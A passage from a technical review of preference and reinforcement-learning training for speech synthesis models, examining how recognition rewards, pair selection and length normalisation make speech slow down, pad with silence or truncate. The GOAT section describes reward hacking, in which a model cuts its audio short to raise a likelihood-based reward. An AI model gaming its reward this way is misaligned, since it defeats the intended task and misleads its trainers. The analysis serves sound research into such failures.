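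The recogniser may transcribe slow speech more accurately, or the synthesiser may pronounce words more clearly when it has more frames, and the experiment doesn't show which causes the improvement. Stretching the finished audio without synthesising it again would isolate the recogniser's effect. The distinction matters less for training, because a reward based on word errors is higher for slower speech in both cases.

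GRPO can amplify a small advantage like this. Because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a difference of one percentage point can produce large advantage values if the outputs are otherwise equally accurate.

In *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, Gao, Li and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) state that text-to-speech models tend to produce slower speech during reinforcement learning to get better recognition results. They attribute this claim to "some works" but cite none and give no figures. Their results table lists error rates and speaker similarity but not speaking rate. The EmphTTS test does measure a reason to expect slowing.

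The length gap in the DPO margin can't explain slowing in their set-up, because they train with GRPO.

A recognition reward may change more than the duration of speech. Li and colleagues cite work by Shin and colleagues in which rewards based on transcription made prosody monotone. A model can become slower and more monotone at the same time, and the word error rate would not show either change.

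### Preference pairs with unequal lengths

Choosing pairs by error rate also selects for length, because some errors change how long the speech lasts. A repeated phrase adds seconds and a skipped phrase removes them, while a mispronounced word may leave the length almost unchanged.

*JoyVoice* (2025), a report by the speech team at JD.com, describes choosing preference pairs by character error rate. The model generates several token sequences for each text, and a speech recogniser transcribes each one so that its errors can be counted. Sequences with no errors are winners, the rest are losers, and training uses every possible winner-loser pair. The report's description does not mention matching the pairs by length.

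This rule counts each failed candidate several times. If seven of ten candidates are error-free, pairing each of them with each of the other three gives 21 pairs, and a single looping candidate is the loser in seven of them.

The rule also introduces the recogniser's bias into the pairs. If slow renderings are more often free of errors, winners will be slower on average than losers with ordinary mispronunciations. Losers that loop have the opposite effect on the length gap because they run long. Suppose all winners last 10 seconds, 80% of losers contain a mispronunciation and last 9.5 seconds, and the remaining 20% loop and last 20 seconds. The average loser then lasts 11.6 seconds, even though the winner is the slower rendering in four pairs out of five. The mean gap would hide this, so length gaps need to be broken down by type of error.

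Preference training reduced JoyVoice's error rates, but these don't measure whether the model's speaking pace changed. In the version that received the training, the character error rate fell from 1.13% to 0.73% on the standard Chinese test and from 6.07% to 5.56% on a harder one. The English word error rate fell from 1.75% to 1.45%. The report's text gives the improvement on the standard Chinese test as 48.4%, but the figures in its table work out to 35%.

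*AlignDPO* uses a stricter procedure, generating 20 to 30 candidates for each combination of text and voice prompt and dividing them into accurate and hallucinated groups. It allows one error in texts of fewer than ten words, but a candidate with any missing word counts as hallucinated, so truncated outputs can serve as rejected examples in preference pairs.

The pipeline then ranks the candidates within each group by word errors, speaker similarity and alignment with the text. One alignment score is the stretch ratio, the measure of stalling described earlier. The winner must also have the higher speaker similarity, and two recognisers must agree on both candidates. The pipeline produced 156,000 pairs.

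The stretch ratio should offset some of the recogniser's bias towards slow speech, because a rendering that stalls ranks lower even if every word is correct. The ratio is less sensitive to a general slowdown. If every phone becomes 20% longer, only those that already lasted between 1.67 and 2 times the prompt's average will newly exceed the threshold of twice that average.

With these pairs, DPO cut the word error rate from 14.2% to 7.0% and the rate of content hallucinations from 29.8% to 15.0%. Adding a loss term for alignment with the text lowered them further, to 5.2% and 11.3%. Both trained models used the same pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the stretch ratio contributed.

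Outputs that never stop can also cause problems in methods that don't use pairs. Gao and colleagues combined GRPO with DiffRO, which passes gradients from a recogniser back through the sampled speech tokens. When they sampled groups of outputs at high temperature, some contained many repeated tokens and never reached a stop token. Applying DiffRO to every output gave an English error rate of 6.24%, worse than the untrained model's 6.07%. Applying it only to outputs with above-average rewards lowered the rate to 5.40%. They attribute the difference to the sequences that never stopped, though the filter also removed other low-scoring outputs.

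### Abrupt shortening

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, saw the opposite failure. Their method, GOAT, trains CosyVoice 2 without a recogniser or human judgements. It assumes that the model already gives good renderings a higher probability than bad ones, and uses that probability as the reward:

$$R(y) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right)^{1/T}.$$

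The training target is a distribution in which each sequence's probability is proportional to its reward. At a temperature $T$ of 1, this is the original model's distribution. A lower temperature shifts the target towards sequences that the original model was already likely to generate.

During training, some models suddenly began to produce much shorter token sequences, and the audio cut off early. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the model gets reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

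The formula suggests a reason, although Vu and colleagues don't give it. The logarithm of the reward is the sum of the token log-probabilities divided by $T$, so every extra token lowers it. At the average of −2.5 per token that they measured for CosyVoice, 50 extra tokens lower it by 125 at $T = 1$ and by about 152 at $T = 0.825$, the lowest temperature in the main experiments. Reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.825 therefore adds about 27 to the shorter sequence's log-probability advantage. The main thing that counteracts this advantage is the very low probability the original model gives the end token in mid-sentence.

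Lower temperatures made the failure more likely, which fits this account. A higher learning rate also made it more likely, which suggests that unstable training was involved too. Liu and colleagues lowered the temperature gradually from 1 and let the learning rate decay after a short warm-up. With a fixed learning rate, the output length collapsed during training. The word error rate in the last epoch before the collapse was 2.64%, compared with 2.16% in the main configuration.

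With the safeguards in place, the method reduced the character error rate on difficult Chinese sentences from 13.7% to about 6.5% under ordinary random sampling. Under CosyVoice 2's own sampling method, which discourages repetition, the rate fell from 8.2% to about 6.3%.

GOAT's reward uses the summed log-probability of an output, as SLiC-HF does, whereas DPO uses log-ratios. GOAT is therefore evidence that speech can be truncated when training uses a summed log-probability, but it doesn't show that the same happens with DPO.

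### Rewards for staying near a target duration

To counter slowing, Gao and colleagues added a reward based on the median length of the group:

$$R_i^{\text{dur}} = -\left|\frac{N_i - N_{\text{med}}}{N_{\text{med}}}\right|.$$

$N_i$ is the number of speech tokens in output $i$ and $N_{\text{med}}$ is the median over all outputs for the same text. An output of median length scores 0, and one that is 20% longer or shorter scores −0.2.

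The example below shows how this affects GRPO. Four renderings of a sentence differ in length, and the recogniser is slightly more accurate on the slower ones. The last column weights the two rewards equally.

| Tokens | Accuracy | Duration reward | Advantage from accuracy alone | Advantage from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.90 | −0.20 | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| 240 | 0.92 | −0.04 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
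| 260 | 0.93 | −0.04 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| 300 | 0.95 | −0.20 | +1.4 | −0.7 |

Adding the duration reward makes training favour the two middle renderings instead of reinforcing the slowest one most. Some pressure towards slow speech remains because the fastest rendering has a more negative advantage than the slowest. A rough measure of this pressure is the sum of each advantage multiplied by the output's distance from the median, which falls from 144 to 32 with the reward.

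In this symmetric group, the duration reward pushes equally against long and short outputs. It reduces the pressure to drift only by increasing the group's standard deviation, which GRPO divides by. The reward also depends on the group's median rather than a fixed duration, so if every rendering became 20% longer, the median would too, and the rewards wouldn't change. By this algebra, the median reward narrows the range of durations and slows a drift, but it can't reverse one that has affected the whole group.

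Gao and colleagues tested it on CosyVoice 2, with groups of eight outputs and the filtered combination of GRPO and DiffRO.

| Rewards | Chinese error rate | English error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 4.280% | 6.074% |
| Recognition | 3.381% | 5.401% |
| Recognition and duration | 3.330% | 5.279% |
| Recognition, duration and diversity | 3.414% | 5.579% |

The paper reports that the duration reward prevented speech from slowing down, but this can't be checked against its table, which contains no speaking rates. The relative improvements in accuracy are about 1.5% and 2.3%, with one figure per configuration and no error bars.

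If slow speech is easier to recognise, preventing it should slightly raise the error rate. A lower error rate would make sense if the duration reward mainly discouraged outputs that loop or stop early, since these are far from the median duration and contain many errors. Counting missing end tokens could test that explanation.

A fixed target avoids the problem of a moving median. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DuraS2ST*, use one for speech translation in dubbing, where the new recording has to fit the time that the original speaker took. Let $\delta$ be the relative difference between the generated length and the target, both counted in acoustic tokens. Their reward first converts this into a margin $u = (\tau - \delta)/s$, where $\tau$ is a tolerance of 5% and $s$ here sets how gradually the reward falls. After simplification, the reward is

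$$R^{\text{dur}} = \frac{\ell\big(\kappa\,\text{clip}(u, -B, B)\big) - \ell(-\kappa B)}{\kappa B}, \qquad \ell(z) = \log \sigma(z).$$

The constant $\kappa$ controls the sharpness of the curve, and $B$ limits the effect of very large or very small errors. With the illustrative values $s = 5\%$, $\kappa = 1$ and $B = 4$, the reward is 0.93 for a perfect match, 0.83 at a 5% difference, 0.68 at 10%, 0.24 at 20%, and zero from 25% onwards.

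The lower limit on the reward matters in GRPO. Under the median formula, an output four times the median length scores −3. One such output in a group of eight would raise the standard deviation so much that differences among the other seven would hardly affect their advantages. A bounded reward limits this effect.

Deng and colleagues also ran GRPO with and without the duration reward on a model not previously trained on duration-matched speech. They measured the average relative error in duration and the share of outputs within 20% of the source duration.

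| | Error, English to Chinese | Error, Chinese to English | Within 20%, English to Chinese | Within 20%, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 62.9% | 39.6% | 48.7% | 30.5% |
| GRPO with duration reward | 25.9% | 34.6% | 45.5% | 30.2% |
| GRPO without duration reward | 56.5% | 38.5% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

The reward clearly reduced the average error when translating into Chinese, but only slightly in the other direction. The share of outputs within 20% did not rise above its starting value in either direction. The reward therefore seems to have corrected large timing errors more than it improved the timing of typical outputs.

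Supervised training had a much larger effect. The model trained on about 440,000 translation pairs with matched durations and also learned to plan its wording and length before speaking. After this training, 99.3% of its translations into Chinese and 93.0% of those into English were within 20%. GRPO then raised these shares to 99.7% and 93.4%.

A translation model can match a target duration without keeping its speaking rate constant, because it also chooses the words. It can produce a shorter translation at the same pace or a longer one spoken faster. Telling these apart requires word counts, as it does in open dialogue.

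### Choosing duration separately

Some systems predict duration with a separate small model, which developers can train without changing the model that generates the sound. *DMOSpeech 2* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies GRPO to such a length predictor. The predictor selects one of 300 lengths, in 100-millisecond steps up to 30 seconds, and a fixed synthesiser generates speech of exactly that length.

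For each text, the training process samples 16 lengths, synthesises speech at each one, and rewards the lengths that give accurate transcripts and a close match to the prompt's voice. Each utterance requires only one choice of length, so the policy's log-probability has one term whether the speech lasts 3 seconds or 12. Duration drift therefore can't come from summing over speech tokens, but the reward could still cause it.

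Training the predictor for 1,500 steps reduced the English word error rate from 3.75% to 1.75% and the Chinese character error rate from 2.00% to 1.53%. Speaker similarity rose in both languages. The synthesiser did not change, so the gains came from better length predictions.

Part of the English gain probably came from correcting a poor starting point. F5-TTS, the slower model from which the researchers derived their synthesiser, had an error rate of 1.95% when it set speech length from the prompt's pace alone. The headline results don't show whether the trained predictor chose longer or shorter speech. Listeners found its output more natural, by 0.43 points in English and 0.26 in Chinese on a scale from −1 to +1, which suggests that it didn't simply slow the speech down.

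EmphTTS uses the same design and adds a reward for placing emphasis on the right words. It used the slowed-down variant described earlier to check whether GRPO had only taught the predictor to choose longer durations. On an emphasis score from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned synthesiser reached 0.70 at normal speed, 0.71 with uniform slowing and 0.75 with the GRPO-trained predictor. Uniform slowing therefore explains little of the improvement in emphasis.

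The result is different for accuracy. On the general English test, the full system had a word error rate of 3.30%, while the same control, uniform slowing alone, had 3.21%. The system's accuracy is therefore not evidence that it does anything more than change the pace of speech.

The predictor sets only the total length, so its advantage in emphasis must come from choosing a suitable length for each sentence. The control would be stronger if the slowed speech had the same average duration as the full system's output. In a listening test, participants preferred the full system's emphasis to that of the slowed speech by 41.7% to 31.7%. They preferred it to that of the normal-speed version by 35.5% to 32.5%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

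*FlexSpeech* gives finer control through a duration model that assigns each phoneme one token, whose value is the phoneme's length in 10-millisecond frames. A phoneme lasting 80 milliseconds and one lasting 160 each take one token, so two renderings of the same phoneme sequence have equal token counts even if their durations differ. In a DPO loss over these tokens, the length gap $D$ is therefore zero, and the length term of the margin disappears without normalisation.

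Preference training of the duration model lowered the error rate from 2.94% to 1.86% in English and from 2.54% to 1.20% in Chinese. Training on 50 pairs gave roughly the same improvement as training on 1,000. Human listeners chose the pairs, following instructions that covered naturalness, abnormal pauses and similarity of prosody. Better timing can therefore reduce recognition errors even when no recogniser is used to choose the pairs.

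### What a duration reward can suppress

A penalty on total duration is the same whether the extra time is used well or badly. Suppose most sampled renderings of a sentence last 5 seconds, or 125 tokens at 25 Hz. A rendering that adds a deliberate 0.8-second pause before the last word uses 20 more tokens, so the median reward is −0.16. A rendering that stutters for 0.8 seconds gets the same penalty, and so does one that draws out every syllable by 16%.

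A speech recogniser is unlikely to penalise a missing pause, because removing the pause leaves the transcript unchanged. Because recognisers are insensitive to pause errors, Liu and colleagues had people check some of CosyVoice 2's outputs in the analysis that preceded GOAT. They found misplaced and unnecessary silences, which the model's uncertainty didn't reliably reveal. A reward that combines recognition accuracy with total duration therefore encourages the model to drop unusual pauses but not to place them correctly.

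How much variation in timing is lost depends on the target. The median reward doesn't penalise pauses that most renderings share, but it discourages less common choices, so it is likely to make timing more uniform. A fixed target taken from a plain reading would also discourage emphasis. Li and colleagues point out for EmphTTS that emphasised words take longer, and that a length estimate based on the prompt's pace often leaves too little time for them. The stretch ratio in AlignDPO has a related weakness, because an emphatic vowel may last more than twice as long as an average phone.

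Gao and colleagues tried to restore some variety by adding a reward for variation in pitch and for differences between the renderings in a group. Error rates rose slightly, as the last row of their results shows. They say this version did best in subjective evaluation but give no listening scores.

A more selective reward could treat articulation rate and pauses separately, for instance by allowing longer silences at punctuation. Human preferences can be more selective still, because a listener can reject an awkward pause and accept an effective one of the same length.

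FlexSpeech also shows that preference training can be used to teach expressive timing. In a second experiment, the preferred examples were phoneme durations from recordings of a Mandarin storyteller, and the rejected ones were the model's own predictions for the same sentences. Error rates stopped improving after about 50 pairs, and listeners' ratings of similarity in voice and prosody levelled off after about 100 pairs.

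## Does dividing the loss by length solve the problem?

Dividing by length can remove some length effects from the DPO margin, but which ones depends on the divisor. Whichever divisor is used, speech can still slow down because of the reward or the choice of preference pairs.

### Choosing what to divide by

Length-normalised DPO divides each response's log-ratio by that response's own token count. Since $a$ and $b$ are the mean log-ratios of winner and loser, the margin becomes

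$$m = \beta\,(a - b).$$

Another option is to divide both log-ratios by one common length $C$, such as the winner's token count or the average of the two counts:

$$m = \frac{\beta\,(N_w a - N_l b)}{C}.$$

Dividing each log-ratio by its own duration in seconds gives the margin $m = \beta R\,(a-b)$, where $R$ is the token rate and $a$ and $b$ are the winner's and loser's mean log-ratios per token. In text-to-speech, dividing by the number of words divides both log-ratios by a common length, because the winner and loser are readings of the same text.

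The table applies these options to the pair from earlier, a 10-second winner and a 12-second loser, both with a mean log-ratio of −0.02. It also includes two pairs in which the winner and loser are equally long and the winner's mean log-ratio is 0.01 higher. The speech runs at 25 tokens and 2.5 words per second unless the column is labelled otherwise. Dividing by 250 tokens would shrink every margin 250-fold, so $\beta$ is rescaled for each divisor: 25 for token counts, 1 for seconds and 2.5 for words. A 10-second pair with a gap of 0.01 then has a margin of 0.25 in every row.

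| Divisor | 10 s winner, 12 s loser, no gap | 20 s pair, gap of 0.01 | 10 s pair at 400 tokens per second, gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | +0.10 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Own token count | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Winner's token count | +0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average token count | +0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Own seconds | 0 | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| Words in the text | +0.10 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

Every divisor stops long sentences from having larger margins than short ones, but only dividing by each response's own length, in tokens or seconds, removes the effect of the two-second gap. Only dividing by a token count removes the effect of the token rate, but a given model's token rate is constant, so retuning $\beta$ does the same.

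Dividing by the winner's token count also makes the size of the margin depend on which rendering wins. If the 12-second rendering wins instead, the margin is −0.08 rather than −0.10, because the divisor is 300.

All of this assumes that training shifts each token's log-ratio by the same amount at any token rate. Suppose instead that the total log-ratios of two 10-second responses differ by 2.5 at both 25 and 400 tokens per second. Ordinary DPO, which sums over tokens, then gives a margin of 0.25 at both rates. Averaging over tokens gives 0.25 at 25 tokens per second but 0.016 at 400, so here it is averaging that would make the margin depend on the tokeniser.

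### What averaging can make worse

Averaging moves a log-ratio closer to zero when the extra tokens are easy to predict. In the earlier example, where the loser's extra two seconds are predictable silence, both log-ratios total −5 and ordinary DPO gives a margin of 0. Dividing by 250 tokens for the winner and 300 for the loser gives means of −0.020 and −0.017, and the margin becomes −0.08, which slightly favours the padded loser.

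Dividing by length also makes a local error contribute less to the margin as the sentence gets longer. Suppose two renderings differ in one mispronounced word, whose ten tokens account for a log-ratio difference of 5. Ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ gives a margin of 0.5 however long the sentence is. With averaging and $\beta = 25$, the margin is 0.5 for a 250-token sentence and 0.25 for a 500-token one.

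Dividing the loss by length means that the longer a runaway output loops, the less each of its tokens is penalised. A loser that loops for 60 seconds at 25 tokens per second has 1,500 tokens, and in ordinary DPO it can dominate the gradient. Averaging prevents that, but each looping token then gets a sixth of the weight of a token in a 250-token loser. GRPO, as introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, has the same weakness because it averages over the tokens of each output. With an advantage of −1.4, each token has a weight of −0.0056 in a 250-token output and −0.0009 in a 1,500-token output.

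### The evidence from text models

The best-known argument for averaging comes from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*. Their method drops the reference model and compares average log-likelihoods directly:

$$m = \beta\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{N_w} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{N_l}\right] - \gamma.$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target that the difference has to exceed. If the 10-second and 12-second renderings have the same average log-likelihood, the margin is $-\gamma$ whichever one is preferred, so neither the length gap nor the token count affects the margin. Unlike in DPO, the margin can differ between pairs at the start of training, because the loss doesn't subtract the original model's log-likelihoods.

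Meng and colleagues argue that a reference-free loss needs the division because, without it, a longer winner starts with a much lower total log-probability than the loser, as in SLiC-HF. When they removed the division, the length-corrected win rate of a Mistral-7B model on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive text. The win rate of an instruction-tuned Mistral model fell from 32.1% to 19.1%.

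Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between response length and average log-likelihood on held-out responses. It was 0.82 for SimPO without division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. These results support averaging token log-probabilities rather than summing them when there is no reference model. They are weaker evidence for averaging in DPO, where the reference model already cancels much of the length effect.

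Despite the low correlation, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's in three of the four main settings and 3% shorter in the fourth.

After readers asked whether the division would help DPO as well, Meng and colleagues added a test to their appendix.

| Setting | Metric | DPO | Length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 15.1% | 21.0% |
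| Mistral, base | Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 26.8% | 21.7% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | Arena-Hard | 16.3% | 15.6% |

The base model learned from UltraFeedback, whose pairs had a strong length bias in this setting. The instruction-tuned model learned from pairs of its own samples, in which winners and losers were of similar length. Meng and colleagues suggest that normalisation didn't help the instruction-tuned model because DPO's reference model already provides a suitable margin for each pair. That would explain the lack of a gain but not a loss of five points. Another possible explanation is a change in the effective $\beta$, since dividing by length only rescales the margin when both responses are equally long.

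Speech pairs sampled from the model itself resemble the instruction-tuned setting, except that their lengths can differ greatly when the rejected sample loops or is truncated. These differences would be worth measuring before deciding to normalise.

Instead of dividing by length, R-DPO, a baseline in the same paper, adds $\alpha(N_w - N_l)$ to the DPO margin. This gives less weight to pairs whose winner is longer and more to pairs whose winner is shorter. In all four main settings, R-DPO's answers were shorter than DPO's, by 1% to 10%, and its length-corrected win rate differed from DPO's by −0.6 to +2.3 points. For speech, $\alpha$ would have to change with the token rate unless the penalty measured length in seconds.

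### Why average likelihood can reward silence

The average log-likelihood rises whenever an output gains tokens that are easier to predict than the rest. The table shows this for a 250-token sentence with CosyVoice's average log-likelihood of −2.5 per token. The −0.1 for a silent token is an assumption, and the truncated row leaves out the log-likelihood penalty for an early end token.

| Output | Tokens | Summed log-likelihood | Average |
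|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sentence | 250 | −625 | −2.5 |
| The same, plus two seconds of silence | 300 | −630 | −2.1 |
| The same, cut off halfway | 125 | −312.5 | −2.5 |

Summing over tokens favours the truncated output, similar to the abrupt shortening observed in GOAT. Averaging removes that incentive but creates an incentive to pad, because the padded output now scores best. Repetition can also raise the average score, since a phrase that has already occurred several times is easy to predict.

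In *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics*, Ren, Yi and colleagues (2026) use GRPO to train a system that edits recordings by replacing part of a token sequence. One reward is the average log-likelihood of the new tokens under a frozen text-to-speech model, CosyVoice 3, which they use to judge whether the edit fits the rest of the sentence. They warn that optimising this reward alone can favour silence or repetition.

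Ren and colleagues therefore add a reward for accurate transcription and give no reward to any output whose word error rate exceeds 20% or whose length differs from the reference segment by more than 20%. With the full set of rewards, the error rate on the larger of two test sets fell from 7.70% to 6.88% for edits that delete words and from 5.12% to 4.97% for edits that insert them. They credit the length constraint with suppressing repetition. They didn't train a version without the safeguards, so their warning about silence and repetition is untested in the paper.

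The danger is greatest when a model generates its own training outputs, as in GRPO, because any silence it produces can earn a reward. SimPO learns from fixed pairs, so a silent output gains only if the pairs favour it. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO, which has no reference model, could in principle reach a low loss while its outputs degenerate. They saw no such collapse with well-chosen settings, and list a small learning rate and varied data among the reasons. Length-normalised DPO is less at risk because the reference model also gives silence a high probability, which keeps the log-ratio near zero, but the dilution described above remains.

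### Is an averaged log-ratio still a reward?

A theoretical objection to averaging follows from the derivation of DPO. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, the reward implied by a policy is $\beta$ times its total log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two renderings of the same prompt with equal rewards therefore have equal total log-ratios, but their averages differ if one is longer.

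By DPO's definition, the 10-second and 12-second renderings aren't equally good, because their total log-ratios are −5 and −6. They were called equally good in the earlier example because their mean log-ratios are equal. The margin of +0.1 is therefore a bias only if quality should be measured per token.

Averaging amounts to a different objective. Let $s(x,y)$ be the score that explains the preferences. A policy that fits the averaged loss perfectly satisfies

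$$\frac{\beta}{N}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = s(x,y) + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{N\,[s(x,y)+c(x)]}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the optimal policy for a KL-constrained objective in which the reward is $N(s+c)$ instead of $s$. Dividing the loss by length has put length back into the solution, because each response's score is now multiplied by its token count. With $\beta = 25$ and $s + c = 0.5$, a 250-token rendering has a log-ratio of 5 and an equally good 300-token rendering has a log-ratio of 6. Training has therefore multiplied the slower rendering's probability relative to the faster one's by about 2.7. If $s + c$ is −0.5, training divides that relative probability by the same factor.

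One defence of averaging is that the averaged loss can be a useful surrogate without being an exact reward. Training on a finite set of pairs stops well short of the optimum with either loss, so the behaviour of the updates during training is what matters. Meng and colleagues also defend averaging because average log-likelihood is close to what guides generation. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the losing response had a higher average log-likelihood than the winning one.

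That last argument is weaker for speech. Average likelihood suits beam search, which compares several candidate sequences and keeps the best. CosyVoice 2 instead samples one token at a time, and the chance of getting a particular utterance depends on the product of its token probabilities.

Dividing by the number of words avoids the objection. In text-to-speech the word count depends only on the prompt, so this is ordinary DPO with a different $\beta$ for each text. The winner and the loser keep their original rewards, but the effect of the length gap remains.

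### Length-normalised DPO on Moshi

Wu and colleagues used length-normalised DPO to train Moshi and compared it with three other losses. They applied it only to Moshi's text stream, so they did not test it on audio tokens. The table gives average scores on three question-answering and two safety benchmarks, and a measure they call replay length.

| Loss | Questions | Safety | Replay length |
|---|---|---|---|
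| Before training | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| DPO | 36.2 | 75.4 | 24.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 73.1 | 41.9 |
| APO-Zero, length-controlled | 39.0 | 77.9 | 54.1 |

Normalised DPO did clearly better than ordinary DPO on the benchmarks and about as well as APO-Zero. Replay length, a measure of timing, more than doubled with all three length-controlled losses, including normalised DPO, but rose only slightly with ordinary DPO.

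Replay length is the number of words the model produces before it reaches 20 padding tokens. Wu and colleagues treat it as a sign of tempo or speaking rate, but it doesn't measure time. It seems more likely that the 20 tokens have to be consecutive, in which case replay length counts the words before the first pause of 1.6 seconds. If they could be spread out, a stream with 65% padding would reach the limit after about 11 text tokens, too few for the 20.8 words measured before training. A higher value could therefore mean longer replies, fewer long pauses, or both, with no change in articulation rate.

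The divisor is also unclear, because the formula divides by $|y^k|$ without defining $k$. The text stream has one slot for each 80-millisecond frame, including padding. If $|y^k|$ counts every slot, it equals the duration in seconds multiplied by 12.5, so long pauses increase the divisor. If it counts only word tokens, the loss is divided by roughly the number of words, but the divisor is zero for a completely silent response. Since many of the rejected examples are prolonged silences, $|y^k|$ probably counts every slot.

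The difference in results may also be due more to $\beta$ than to normalisation. The appendix gives one value, 0.3, for DPO and APO-Zero. A nine-second reply has about 112 text slots, so if ordinary DPO also used 0.3, its margin was as large as that of normalised DPO with a $\beta$ of about 34. Ordinary DPO's loss would then saturate much earlier and leave the model closer to where it started. Results for normalised DPO at other values of $\beta$ also support this explanation.

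| $\beta$ in normalised DPO | Questions | Safety | Replay length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39.0 | 79.0 | 54.1 |
| 0.3 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |
| 0.5 | 38.4 | 77.9 | 47.5 |
| 2.0 | 38.2 | 79.3 | 34.5 |

Replay length falls steadily as $\beta$ rises, and a $\beta$ near 34 could plausibly bring it close to ordinary DPO's 24.1. Running both losses at matched effective values of $\beta$ would settle the question.

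The choice of pairs had a larger effect than the choice of loss. Wu and colleagues trained with normalised DPO on several subsets of their data. Replay length was 26.5 with pairs that differed only in what the model said, and 26.1 with pairs in which the rejected response interrupted the user. It was 88.5 with pairs in which the rejected response was silence and the preferred one was speech. Training on those pairs teaches the model to avoid padding, and dividing the loss by length does not prevent that.

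For the final model, they reduced the share of silent losers, which brought replay length down to 51.4. They still needed a "padding multiplier" of 2 at deployment, which presumably makes padding more likely. When they trained a version of Moshi with a different voice on the same data, replay length rose from 19.3 to 91.3, and they set the multiplier to 2.6.

### Instability in Voxtral TTS

*Voxtral TTS* contains the only direct report of normalisation causing problems in a speech model, and it concerns a different kind of loss. The developers used standard DPO for the semantic tokens, which the model predicts one by one. The acoustic tokens come from flow matching, which learns the velocity that moves random noise towards the right acoustic values.

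Flow matching gives no log-probability for each token, so the acoustic loss uses prediction errors. Let $e_\theta$ be the squared error of the predicted velocity in one frame. The developers sum it over the frames of winner and loser and take the difference:

$$\Delta_\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{N_w} e_\theta(y_{w,i}) - \sum_{i=1}^{N_l} e_\theta(y_{l,i}).$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$, which falls as the policy reduces its error on the winner relative to its error on the loser. $N_w$ and $N_l$ count frames here, so there are 12.5 terms per second of speech, even though each frame has 36 acoustic values.

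The report says in one sentence that normalising by the winner's length "causes instability", and it gives no figures or training curves. As the first table showed for DPO, this division does not remove the effect of the length gap, because a loser six times as long as its winner still contributes six times as many terms.

The scale of the loss may have mattered more. If the developers kept $\beta$ at 0.5, dividing by 125 frames would make the margin for a ten-second winner 125 times smaller. The sigmoid would rarely saturate, so the loss would keep updating the model long after the summed version had stopped. This is a guess, but it fits their remark that training is sensitive to the acoustic loss. They also used a very low learning rate, $8 \times 10^{-8}$.

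The summed losses worked fairly well. After training, the word error rate fell in eight of nine languages, most sharply in German, from 4.08% to 0.83%. It rose in Hindi, from 3.39% to 4.99%. The developers also found that the model skipped fewer words. They don't report durations, so the speaking rate may have changed. The finding justifies caution about this divisor, but it doesn't show that averaging is unstable for discrete speech tokens.

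### Scoring winner and loser separately

Changing the shape of the loss is another way to limit the effect of length. In October 2026, Vu and colleagues compared DPO with three alternatives on speech tokens. The study shows how much the outcome depends on the loss, but it doesn't test normalisation because all four methods used summed log-probabilities.

Write $u_w$ and $u_l$ for $\beta$ times the total log-ratios of winner and loser. DPO depends only on their difference. WPO multiplies the DPO loss by a weight that is higher for pairs the current model finds likely. In its basic form, this weight uses average token log-probabilities, so length normalisation enters the weight but not the margin. APO-zero and NCA treat the two scores separately:

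$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO}} = 1 - \sigma(u_w) + \sigma(u_l),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log\sigma(u_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-u_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-u_l).$$

APO-zero and NCA both favour a higher score for the winner and a lower one for the loser. At the first update they push the model in the same direction as DPO, so they don't remove the length gap. They differ from DPO when all tokens become less likely. If every token's log-ratio falls by the same amount in the 250-token winner and 300-token loser, with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's loss keeps dropping towards zero because the longer loser's score always falls further. APO-zero's loss drops from 1 to about 0.96, then rises because the winner's score is getting worse. NCA's loss improves by less than 1% before it rises.

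NCA also limits how far the winner's score should rise. The loss is lowest at $u_w = \log 2$, which for $\beta = 0.1$ is a total log-ratio of 6.9, or 0.028 per token for a 250-token recording. Vu and colleagues measured an average of 0.033 on CosyVoice. This target is a total for the whole recording, so the target per token still falls as recordings get longer.

The table gives word error rates for CosyVoice with real recordings as winners. The untrained model's rates were 3.87% on LibriTTS and 4.27% on the English Seed-TTS test.

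| Loss | LibriTTS, $\beta = 0.1$ | LibriTTS, $\beta = 0.01$ | Seed-TTS, $\beta = 0.1$ | Seed-TTS, $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.59% | 29.78% | 6.33% | 63.02% |
| WPO | 4.81% | 25.57% | 6.58% | 49.08% |
| APO-zero | 3.73% | 3.77% | 3.70% | 3.77% |
| NCA | 3.76% | 3.67% | 3.74% | 3.39% |

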